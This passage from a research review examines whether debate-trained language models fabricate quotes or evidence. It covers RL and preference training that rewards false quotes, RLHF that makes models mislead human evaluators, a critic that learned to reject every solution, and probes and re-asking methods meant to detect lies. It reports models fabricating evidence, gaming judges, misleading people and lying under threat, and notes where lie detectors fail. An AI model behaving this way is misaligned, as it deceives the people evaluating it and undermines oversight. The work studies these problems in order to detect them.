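Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making it more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If false quotes earn a higher reward than real ones, a trained debater may produce more of them even when it writes only one draft.

In the 2023 experiments at Anthropic, Radhakrishnan trained debaters that started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. A judge model then gave a logit to each answer, which is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The debater's reward was the logit for its own answer minus the logit for the other one. If p is the judge's probability for the debater's answer, counting only the two answers, this difference is

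reward = log(p / (1 − p))

Raising the judge's confidence in a debater's answer from 50% to 67% increases the reward by about 0.7, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. A debater that is already winning can therefore still gain a lot from one more convincing quote, whether or not the quote is real.

The trained debaters won more often, and choosing among several drafts improved them further. Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them. He thought the debaters were learning to find the best evidence for their side. The amount they quoted stayed about the same during training. He had planned to penalise them if they began quoting much more or tried to quote the whole passage, but they didn't.

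The amount of quotation stayed constant in these runs, so any rise in false quotes is unlikely to have come mainly from the debaters quoting more. The share of quotes that were false could still have changed.

Radhakrishnan told the judge to trust only verified quotes, which should have discouraged debaters from inventing them. But in some runs he also trained the judge to predict the correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps. This training could have changed how much a false quote helped a debater. The judge would learn to treat unverified quotes as a bad sign if they came mostly from the debater with the wrong answer, but it could learn to ignore whether quotes were verified if both sides produced unverified ones equally often. Testing whether debaters fabricate quotes in response to incentives would therefore require measuring the judge's reaction at several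 points in training.

### Training on pairs of speeches

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B first by having it imitate speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, and then by having it debate copies of itself. In each of those debates, one debater wrote two versions of its opening speech and two replies to follow each one, giving four possible endings. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer across the endings that included that speech.

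The researchers then used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs. The standard method records only which output is better, while their version also records by how much. For two speeches with rewards C₀ and C₁, the target preference for the first speech is

σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and γ is 7. If the first speech leaves the judge 10 percentage points more confident, the target is σ(0.7), or about 67%. The model meets the target when

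β × (change in the log odds of writing the first speech) = γ(C₀ − C₁)

With β = 0.5, the log odds of the first speech against the second change by 14(C₀ − C₁).

This formula shows how training could create a habit of fabrication. Suppose a debater puts a fake quote in 30% of its speeches, and each fake raises the judge's confidence by 10 points. Those numbers are invented, but with the researchers' settings the odds of writing a fake would be multiplied by e¹·⁴, or about 4.1. If training reached its target exactly, 63% of the debater's speeches would contain a fake. If each fake instead cost 10 points, the rate would fall to about 10%. (Real training only approximates this target, and the researchers' method also includes a small extra term that makes the better speech more likely.)

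The formula does not depend on whether the model represents the quote as false, and the contents of the story affect it only by changing the judge's confidence. The same training could therefore produce more false quotes from a model that lies, a model that is indifferent to truth, or a model that makes random errors, some of which happen to help it win.

In the experiment, the judge could see which quotes had failed the check. After debate training, the model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the model trained only by imitation. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. These results suggest that quoting more was useful, but they don't show how often the quotes were false. If 5% of the quoted words were false both before and after debate training, the number of false words would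 have nearly doubled. The share would have had to fall to about 2.6% for the number to stay the same.

A debater can also quote more without giving more evidence. In the debate about whether a man wants to marry his girlfriend forever, one trained debater quotes a long passage in which he finds that the elevator is broken, kicks its door and looks up a number to complain, and presents this as proof of his "steadfast commitment to marriage". The program accepted the quote, but the passage hardly supports the claim. If the judge rewards long verified quotes, training can encourage debaters to add them even when they are irrelevant.

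The opponent probably did little to discourage false claims. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate in one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-turn debates. They also found little evidence that refutations affected the judge's decisions. In these debates, the program's marks probably deterred false quotes more than the risk that an opponent would expose them.

Consultants, by contrast, used 70% fewer quotes after training, although the results varied so much that this was barely statistically significant. One set of transcripts suggests that training may also have changed how they mark quotes. The question is why a character called Burnett wants to collect a 99th body. The consultant trained only by imitation quotes a line about ending the war by capturing an enemy leader, and the program accepts it. The fully trained consultant puts the same line in ordinary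 quotation marks, labelled "Quote 1", where the program doesn't check it.

The line is real, so this isn't fabrication. The consultant also had nothing obvious to gain by leaving out the tags, because the prompt told the consultancy judge to trust only tagged quotes. It may have just drifted from the required format. But if the researchers counted only tagged quotes, some of the 70% drop could come from less tagging.

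### Training for human approval

A model can also learn to persuade people without taking part in a debate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model usually learns from a second model's predictions of human ratings. One version of the reward came from people's ratings of arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and another came from ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses.

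The researchers then gave people only three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, these people could read the passage. Training barely improved the model's answers, but it made people approve of them more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward based on Khan and colleagues' ratings, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the ChatbotArena reward.

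Wen and colleagues found that the model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but that the later fabrications were more persuasive to people. Some of the early ones were nonsensical or irrelevant. The study gives no fabrication rate, so we can't tell whether the model also fabricated evidence more often after training.

In one example, the question is whether redirecting money to open-access journals would improve publications or give publishers more funds. Before training, the model makes a vague argument about subscriptions and fees. Afterwards, it defends the same wrong answer with apparent quotes full of economic statistics, which the researchers describe as fabricated. One puts the benefit to Australia at $25.8 million a year, or 0.03% of the country's economic output. These figures imply an economy less than a tenth of Australia's actual size. But an evaluator with three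 minutes probably wouldn't check the arithmetic, and one evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers instead of answers that people would approve of. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Of the experiments here, this comparison comes closest to testing incentives, because the researchers changed what the training rewarded. It is good evidence that training for approval made wrong answers more misleading. But the researchers measured how often people made mistakes, and invented quotes were only one possible cause, since the model trained for approval also cherry-picked real passages and argued more consistently.

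This experiment provides little evidence about whether the model represented its wrong answers as wrong. The model chose which answer to defend, whereas a debater in the dishonest role has to defend a wrong one. When the model chose wrongly, it may have misread the passage. Training could then have made it better at defending its choices without giving it any representation of which ones were mistaken.

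### A critic that rejects everything

In 2026, researchers reported training debaters on competition mathematics. One model proposed a solution, a critic always tried to get it rejected, and a judge decided whether to accept it. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in the main experiment the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B.

In debates with four turns, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge began rejecting many more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly and to a lesser extent when the judge was another copy of Qwen.

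The proposer's solutions nevertheless became more accurate. The judge may have been unreliable but still more likely to accept correct solutions than incorrect ones. If it accepted 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, the proposer would lose most of the time but be four times as likely to win with a correct solution. The training method compared several attempts at the same problem, so a modest advantage could be enough to encourage correct solutions.

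Accuracy can therefore rise while the arguments become less truthful. If debaters trained on the story questions also became better at answering them, this wouldn't show that they had stopped inventing quotes.

The critic's behaviour is strong evidence that training can increase false claims when they are rewarded, although these claims were verdicts on solutions, not quotes. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the rules, because the critic gains from every rejection and speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer shows to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. If spurious critiques became rarer under those rules, that would be even stronger evidence that incentives affect how often the critic makes them. The published curves come from a single random seed, so the size of the effect could differ in another run.

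The critic may not have known that the solution was correct, even though its change of mind looks like an admission that it did. Training may have rewarded the whole sequence of agreeing and then rejecting, since a critic that starts out friendly may seem fairer when it attacks later. The early agreement could then be just as automatic as the final rejection. Comparing how often the critic agreed with correct and incorrect solutions would be more informative. If it agreed equally often with both, its opening statement wouldn't be evidence of what it knew.

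### Carrying the results over to unchecked claims

A quote check discourages only the falsehoods it can detect. Suppose that 30% of a debater's drafts contain a fake quote that the check will flag, and another 14% contain no fakes but misattribute a real quote. The debater writes four drafts, and a scorer picks one, ranking drafts with misattributed quotes above accurate drafts and flagged drafts last. Fake quotes would then appear in 0.8% of the chosen arguments, and misattributed quotes in 1 − 0.86⁴, or about 45%. Selection would make the debater more misleading, even though the transcript would contain almost no unverified quotes.

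Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Training made the model's errors harder to find. Its incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's incorrect programs usually failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program satisfied its evaluator but passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

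The debate results are therefore most relevant where somebody can check the evidence as reliably as a program can match words. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on verifiable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. But they point out that a model may know things it can't easily cite. They also think judges did worse without quotes because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

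Without the check, optimisation won't necessarily increase false claims. If true claims are more persuasive, selection will still favour them. If the judge can't tell true claims from false ones and has no preference between them, the rate of false claims should stay about the same. The risk is greatest when a false claim can be more specific than the truth, as with the statistics about Australia. We can't tell from the results with verified quotes which of these cases applies to paraphrases, summaries of web pages or claims about what a character wanted.

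Experimenters could train two copies of the same debater from the same starting point. One copy's judge would see the program's marks and the other's wouldn't, but the experimenters would record the results of the check for both. After training, both copies would write one draft per argument, along with neutral summaries containing quotations. If the copy trained without marks invented more quotes than the other in both debates and summaries, training would have given it a general habit of fabrication. If it invented more only in debates, its fabrication would depend on the contest. Neither result would show that it internally represented the quotes as false.

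## Testing whether the debater knew the quote was false

A debater may invent more quotes when they help it win without knowing that any of them are false. To find out what it knew, experimenters need evidence from outside the argument it gave the judge. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) summarises results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four language models. The best detector overall was another model that read the transcripts, but it failed on a set of answers that were lies only if the speaker knew they were false.

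### Private reasoning

The easiest test is to read the debater's reasoning, or a private scratchpad like the one in Khan and colleagues' debates. If the debater in the Teena debate wrote, "The lecture happens at dinner. I'll put it on the trail, since the judge can't check," and then produced the invented line about the trail, that would be strong evidence that it knew the line was false. It would also meet the standard for strategic deception in *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025), which requires reasoning that acknowledges the truth and the choice to depart from it, and that explains how the falsehood serves the goal.

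Most notes will be vaguer. "I need a quote that puts the lesson on the trail" could begin an honest search for evidence. "Something like: Eddie taught her all the way up" might come from a model that thinks the quote tags allow paraphrase. A note is a plan to invent a quote only if it shows that the model represented the line as missing from the source text or altered from it.

A model's notes prove much less when they don't mention that the quote is false, as the model may leave things out. Developers may also hide its reasoning, and what it does write may not match its other answers. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy motions. After each speech, the debater bet on its chances of winning and explained the bet in private. Fewer than about half of the explanations contained a number. When they did, the number disagreed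 with the bet between 9.4% and 20.4% of the time, depending on the set-up.

If a debater's notes seem to contain a plan to invent a quote, experimenters can test whether the plan influenced the argument by deleting it and generating the argument again. If the invented quote usually disappears without the plan and returns when they restore it, the plan probably had an effect. They should also try deleting an irrelevant sentence instead, since any edit might change the argument.

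A second model can read the notes when there are too many for people. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. Some of these models fabricate academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, then deny it when asked. The model reading the notes had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5). But the researchers had designed the hidden beliefs to appear in the written reasoning, which made them easier to find. For the models that fabricate citations, the lies tested were also the denials rather than the citations, so detecting one doesn't show that the model represented any particular citation as false when it wrote it.

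### Asking the same model again

A researcher can start a new conversation with the same model, give it the story and the quote, and ask whether those exact words appear in the story, without mentioning a debate. Starting a new conversation prevents the model from defending what it said earlier.

The list of quotes the model is asked to judge should include real ones, because otherwise a model that rejects everything would seem to recognise all its inventions. If a model rejects 96 of its 100 false quotes and only 5 of 100 real ones, it can tell them apart when asked. If it instead accepts 60 of the false quotes, sincere error is a better explanation for those 60 than strategic fabrication.

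*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a factual claim with a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. The researchers also ask about the claim three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. A model that repeats a false belief is inaccurate but still honest. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record no belief and don't count a lie.

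Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A model that copies quotes more accurately than its predecessor may therefore be no more honest.

In a debate, S would be the debater's claim that the story contains a line, and B would be its answer to the neutral question. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains in its summary of the benchmark that MASK skips the neutral questions when the prompt supplies the facts. This shortcut is reasonable when the prompt states a fact outright, but it wouldn't carry over to debate, because a 5,000-token story never states that a particular line is missing and the model has to work that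 out.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a closer match, a task that tests whether a model makes up a value that a supplied document doesn't contain. Debate researchers could likewise ask a model for a line that they know isn't in the story. If the model usually replies that it can't find one, it can recognise when a line is missing, but if it keeps supplying lines, its tendency to make them up doesn't depend on the debate.

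Re-asking can mislead because it measures what the model can work out later. It directs the model to one line and prompts a search that the model may never have made while it was busy writing its argument. Similarly, a person who misquotes a novel from memory can spot the mistake on opening the book, but that doesn't show that they lied.

Research on hallucination suggests that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still confidently state a falsehood without lying. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes rewording the question after a confident error. If an equivalent wording produces the right answer, the model had access to the relevant knowledge but applied it inconsistently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looks for cases in which a model has the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty.

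Experimenters can test what the debater knew closer to the moment of writing by replaying the debate and stopping the model just before it opens the quote. They would then ask it whether the story contains a sentence that places Eddie's lesson on the trail. If it answers yes, that suggests the debater had misread the story. If it answers no, the debater could have recognised the problem at that point, though the question may have prompted a search that it wouldn't have made on its own.

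Asking "Did you lie?" is a less direct test. Ren and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o after removing the pressure to lie, for example by taking the model out of its assigned persona. The model's answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. But a debater might also say it lied when it had made an honest mistake. To check for this, experimenters should ask the same question after known copying errors and see whether the model admits to lying just as often. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which is often used in experiments on hidden behaviour, was unreliable at reporting on itself.

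### Resampling the argument

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so its argument can change when experimenters regenerate it from the same point in the debate. Over, say, 20 attempts, the debater might invent nearly the same quote each time, invent a different one each time, or mostly use real quotes.

A debater could produce the same false quote in every run by mistake or on purpose. If the passages about the hike and the lecture at dinner use similar words, the model may merge them each time. A debater that deliberately picks the most useful falsehood could also keep settling on the same one.

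Invented quotes that vary between runs are just as ambiguous. They could come from a model that fills a gap with whatever sounds right, which is probably how most people imagine confabulation. A lying debater could also produce them, because the runs share no memory and so it has no reason to keep its story consistent.

Resampling is more useful for finding out what the model can do. If 14 of the 20 arguments correctly place the lecture at dinner, ignorance is unlikely to explain the other six. Not seeing the invention again is weaker evidence, because a debater that invents the line in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of never doing so in 20 (0.9²⁰).

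Regenerating the argument can also show how early the false quote became likely. Experimenters could generate the argument 20 times with the original private notes, then 20 times with new notes. If the quote appears in 18 arguments with the original notes and three with new ones, something in the original notes made it likely, even if they contain no plan to lie. The cause might be a decision to deceive, or only a sentence in the notes that misplaced the lecture.

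### What the debater believed about the answer

A debater's role is only a rough guide to what it believes, since a debater in the dishonest role may think its answer is right. Experimenters have to ask the debater which answer it believes before they assign sides, because the assignment could affect the reply.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured models' beliefs in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Four models answered each question five times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its position, which left 145.

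A model judge rated all four models more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But a second judge, which compared single arguments, preferred those written against the models' beliefs. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence and examples. If that also happens in debates about stories, a debater arguing against its belief will quote more and so have more chances to misquote.

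Carro and colleagues call their way of measuring belief relatively weak. A model can give a consistent answer because the question's wording favours it, and dropping the questions a model answers inconsistently leaves an easier set. The method would still improve on the role comparison, because experimenters could compare debaters that reject the answer they have to defend to debaters in the same role that accept it.

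A debater can believe its answer is wrong without knowing that its quote is false. For example, it may realise that the hike didn't include a lesson and still misremember a line while looking for the best available evidence. A debater may also think its answer is right, find no quotable support, and knowingly invent a line.

Concessions raise the same problem. As Khan and colleagues found, debaters conceded much more often when they were defending the wrong answer, which suggests that they often recognised the weakness of their case. Imagine that a debater concedes in 20% of debates when it believes its answer is wrong and 2% when it believes its answer is right. If both beliefs are equally likely beforehand, a concession raises the probability that it believes its answer is wrong to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%. No concession lowers it only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98), or 45%. (These rates are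 invented.)

The timing of a concession also matters. A debater that concedes in its opening argument presumably got its doubts from the story, but one that concedes in the third round may have changed its position after reading its opponent's arguments. It might also withdraw a quote in that round because the opponent had shown that the line was missing from the story. That wouldn't show that the debater knew the line was missing when it first used it.

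### Private confidence

Models can be sincerely wrong about how well they are arguing. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters put their chances of winning at 72.9% on average before they saw an opposing argument, and at 83.3% after the last speech. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides were at least 75% confident of winning by the end, although only one side could win.

The opponent couldn't see these bets, so overstating them would have gained nothing in the debate. Copies of the same model also became more confident when told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, with their average rising from 50.0% to 57.1%. In another version, the researchers asked the models to consider why the opponent might win, and confidence rose by only about three points during the debate. This fits sincere neglect of the other side's case better than bluffing.

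A debater that overrates its case so easily could also overrate its evidence. But in these policy debates, the models bet on whether they would win, not on whether a quote was real. A debater that lies may expect to win because the judge can't detect the lie. The models may also have expressed some of their private confidence because they were playing the role of a debater.

A better test would be to ask the debater for a separate probability that each quote's exact words are in the story. If it gives its real quotes 95% on average and its invented ones 93%, it probably can't distinguish them when asked. An average of 15% for the invented ones would show that it can. Experimenters should reward accurate probabilities separately from winning, so that the debater has no reason to give its invented quotes a high probability. This would still be a new question asked after the debater produced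 the quotes, so the answers may not show what it knew while producing them.

### Reading the activations

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to separate lies from honest answers using these numbers. This requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't usually have for commercial systems.

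Wang and colleagues studied QwQ-32b, a model that reasons before it answers. They gave it facts and asked yes-or-no questions about them. One version of the prompt threatened that the model would be deleted if it told the truth, and it then lied at least 60% of the time in every category of facts. The researchers subtracted its activations under a neutral prompt from those under the threat, and found the main direction, v, in which they differed. They scored new activations, a, by how closely they pointed the same way:

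p = (cos(a, v) + 1) / 2

A score near 1 means a close match. This method detected deception with 89% accuracy. The researchers also added the direction v to the model's activations while it answered prompts that left it free to lie or be honest. The model then lied 40% of the time, up from 0%, so v seems to have some causal connection with lying.

The 89% is less convincing as evidence that the probe would work in debates. The test compared prompts that contained the threat with prompts that didn't, so a probe that had learned to recognise threats could also have done well. That clue would be missing in a debate, because debaters in both roles get the same instructions apart from the answer.

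Checking features already labelled as deception may not help either. DeLeeuw and colleagues used tools that split a model's activations into features and label each one with a topic. When models lied in a hidden-role game, most features labelled as deception stayed inactive. Turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down didn't stop the models from lying.

#### A control for being wrong

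False answers may look different inside a model simply because they are false. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tries to rule this out by comparing two versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One, the liar, learned to give correct answers normally and wrong ones after a trigger. The other, the "naive liar", learned only the same wrong answers.

Nyoma measures how much of the activity falls outside its main patterns. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix of activations (the strengths of its main patterns, from largest to smallest), the residual rank is

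RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

In the smaller GPT-2, the value was 0.165 for the liar and 0.077 for the naive liar, although they gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between the liar's answer and its knowledge. But the liar's prompts also contained the trigger, which could have changed the activations. GPT-2's pretraining data probably included many of the facts, so the naive liar may also have had some knowledge of the correct answers.

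Nyoma also tested newer models without special training. Phi-3-mini averaged 0.117 for honest answers, 0.198 for hallucinations and 0.300 for lies that a role-play prompt had asked for, and the three groups didn't overlap. Qwen2.5-7B's averages were closer together, at 0.198, 0.227 and 0.279. Hallucinations also scored higher than honest answers in the smallest Qwen model, where Nyoma accepts that the measure can confuse deception with uncertainty.

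In a bluffing game, the models had to make up their own lies. All 24 of Qwen2.5-7B's lies and all 11 of Phi-3-mini's had a higher residual rank than the same model's truthful answer to the same question. The prompt still told them to make someone believe something false, so these weren't spontaneous lies. Longer prompts also raise residual rank, but when Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying prompts in a test on the smallest Qwen model, all 20 lies still scored higher.

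The perfect scores also come from an easier task than the one in a debate. That task was to pick the lie from a pair of answers, one honest and one dishonest. In a debate, we have a single false quote and don't know whether it is a lie.

Debate researchers could still borrow the idea of a control. They could insert "All the way up the trail, Eddie taught Teena about isotopes" into one copy of the story, then have the model write that same quote with each copy. The quote would be false only with the unaltered copy, but the model would also be composing it there and copying it in the other case. A probe might detect only that difference, which wouldn't separate fabrication from confabulation because neither involves copying. The comparison therefore needs a third group of false quotes that are known to be honest mistakes, and to find those, researchers would already need a way to tell confabulation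 from fabrication.

#### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

Researchers can easily collect lies by instructing a model to lie. A probe trained on these lies is useful for debate only if it also works when the model invents a quote without being told to, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether probes trained on instructed deception also detect spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed cases the prompt told the model to deceive, while in the spontaneous cases it only gave the model an incentive. The best probe trained on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous deception, close to the 0.934 of a probe trained on spontaneous cases.

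The probe trained on instructed examples did much worse when it had to distinguish fabrication from omission. It correctly labelled only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 92.5% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. It may have labelled some of the other 83.6% as omissions rather than honest answers. But debate researchers need to identify fabrications specifically, since a debater in either role leaves things out.

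*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger failure. Its detector separated instructed deception from honest responses almost perfectly. For spontaneous deception, it scored the deceptive response above an honest response to the same prompt between 53% and 72% of the time, where random scoring would give 50%. At the researchers' threshold, it flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. They don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. An outright invention might be easier to detect, but that would need to be tested.

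Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop with models that had learned to lie through training. Detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but 0.50–0.65 on lies learned through training. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Debaters are playing a part, which adds another difficulty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors: Role-Play Failures and Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. A probe that reacts to role-play could flag everything a debater in the dishonest role says, including its accurate quotes. Experimenters should test any probe on accurate quotes from both the honest and dishonest roles.

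Training a new probe on debaters' own false quotes wouldn't avoid the problem. Comparing the quotes with the story shows which ones are false, but not which ones the debater knew were false. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A probe trained only on labels from that comparison might detect misquotation very well without revealing whether the debater knew a quote was false.

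### Three sets of results for one quote

The table shows how the tests fit together, using the invented line about the trail as an example. The results are hypothetical. In every case, the debater has the dishonest role and writes the same quote.

| Test | Knowing fabrication is likely | Sincere error is likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | "The lecture is at dinner. I'll move it to the trail." | "Eddie explains isotopes as they climb. Quote that." | "I need a vivid quote about the lesson on the trail." |
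| Ten later questions about whether the story contains the line | It answers no ten times | It answers yes eight times | It answers no ten times |
| 20 new arguments | 15 invent a line, usually after a similar plan | 17 merge the same two passages | 11 invent a line, in nine different wordings, and nine use real quotes |
| Five questions about the right answer before the debate | It picks the correct answer every time | It picks the wrong answer four times | It picks the correct answer every time |
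| Probe trained on instructed lies | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Slightly below the threshold |

In the column where knowing fabrication is likely, the debater's notes are the main evidence. Without them, the other results would look much like the undecided case. The evidence of sincere error is convincing because the debater misplaces the lecture in its notes, repeats the mistake outside the debate and prefers the wrong answer before it has a side to defend.

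In the undecided case, the debater could recognise that the line was missing and that its answer was wrong. It may have noticed both and invented the line to win. Or it may have started a quote because its argument needed one, then completed it fluently without checking the story. The varied wordings fit either explanation, and a score below the probe's threshold can't rule out a lie because the probe misses most spontaneous lies.

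Stopping the debater just before the quote and asking where Eddie gave Teena the lecture might help. If it said on the trail, sincere error would become more likely. If it said at dinner, we still wouldn't know whether it would have considered this without being asked.

When experimenters can't tell whether a debater knew a quote was false, they should report the quote as undecided rather than count it as a knowing fabrication or a sincere error. If they examine 100 false quotes and find 12 knowing fabrications, 30 sincere errors and 58 undecided cases, the share of knowing fabrications could be anywhere from 12% to 70%, even if every decided case is classified correctly. They shouldn't assume that the undecided quotes divide in the same proportions as the others. Quotes are easier to classify when the debater wrote down its plans, so knowing fabrications without such notes would mostly end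 up undecided.

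## What false quotes mean for debate as a test of deception

In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, model judges picked the correct answer 76% of the time, so the debater in the dishonest role won the other 24%. That debater can win by lying, but it also wins when it misquotes the story by accident, when its opponent argues badly, or when the judge makes a mistake that neither debater caused, so the 24% doesn't measure how often lies fool the judge. To measure how well debate copes with deception, experimenters have to work out how many of those wins depended on false evidence, and how much of that evidence the debater internally represented as false.

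### How much weight judges give to quotes

In both debate and consultancy, judges did worst when the experts could present only arguments. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the side arguing for the wrong answer being able to lie more easily. That is plausible, but banning quotes also takes away the honest side's best evidence. Even if neither debater said anything false, a judge without quotes would probably make more mistakes, because they would have only two confident summaries to compare. One way to test the explanation is to count the claims in the arguments-only debates that contradict the story. If the extra mistakes came mainly in debates with many such claims, lying would be the likelier cause.

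Quotes also protect the judge only if the judge treats real and unverified ones differently. Khan and colleagues, who list trust in unverified quotes as a form of sycophancy, got their model judges to respond to relabelled quotes only after explaining the quote system more explicitly and adding advice for the judge's reasoning stage. The experimenters wanted this response, but it meant that the judge discounted real quotes that had been relabelled on the correct side. An honest-role debater that drops one word from a long quote could lose in the same way, and its opponent would win without having said anything false.

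A win rate depends on both the debaters and the judge, so we can't compare the honesty of two debaters by their win rates before different judges.

### Fact checks that helped the wrong side

In 2026, a researcher tested whether a judge does better when it can check a few of the debaters' claims. The debates were about three fictional continents, and Claude Opus 4.6 generated a page-long description of each. Each of the 106 questions had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's.

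Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both with access to the description, debated each question three times. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and had no access to the description. It could send claims from the debate to a checker, another copy of the 70B model that did have access. The checker was supposed to answer "yes" if the description supported a claim, "no" if it contradicted the claim, and "not addressed" if it did neither.

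| Judge | Dishonest role wins with no checks | With 1 check | With 2 checks | With 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Each percentage is out of 318 debates. With 20 checks, the 70B judge made no mistakes, but the researcher tried this on only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 7% would get all 39 right about 6% of the time if the debates were independent.

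The judge read the same transcripts regardless of how many checks it had, but giving the 70B judge two checks raised the dishonest role's wins from about six to about 30.

The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim from the honest side, and the checker had answered that it was false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the party had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no". In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge instead confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side and concluded that this side had the better argument.

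A better checker might fix most of the 70B judge's problem. That problem is also less serious for quote checks like Khan's, which cover every tagged quote and don't rely on a model's reading of the text. But the 8B judge's mistake could easily occur with those checks too. A mark beside a real quote confirms only that the words are in the story, and a weak judge may take it as confirmation of the answer.

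With no quotes and no checks, the dishonest side could have made up anything, yet it beat the 70B judge only 1.9% of the time. One possible reason is that it didn't make much up. In the one round the researcher printed, about the blockade, the honest side says that the country's iron output overtook its earlier bronze output and that its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest side accepts both facts and argues that they matter less than they seem. We can't tell from one round what the other debates were like, but if most dishonest-role debaters argued this way, the judge's near-perfect record would be weak evidence of how it would handle a debater that invented facts.

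### Wins that don't need a lie

Most of the mistakes that human judges made in Khan and colleagues' debates stemmed at least partly from how the honest debater argued for the correct answer. It chose its quotes badly in 67% of the mistakes and didn't respond adequately to its opponent in 26%. The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and selected the wrong answer by accident in 4%. These percentages overlap because some mistakes had several causes. The dishonest debater may also have said something false in many of these debates, but the false claim didn't necessarily decide the outcome.

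The order of the answers can also decide a debate. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when Khan and colleagues swapped the two answers' positions, in some cases despite being more than 98% confident, so they judged every debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues found a related bias towards whoever spoke second in debates where the two sides take turns.

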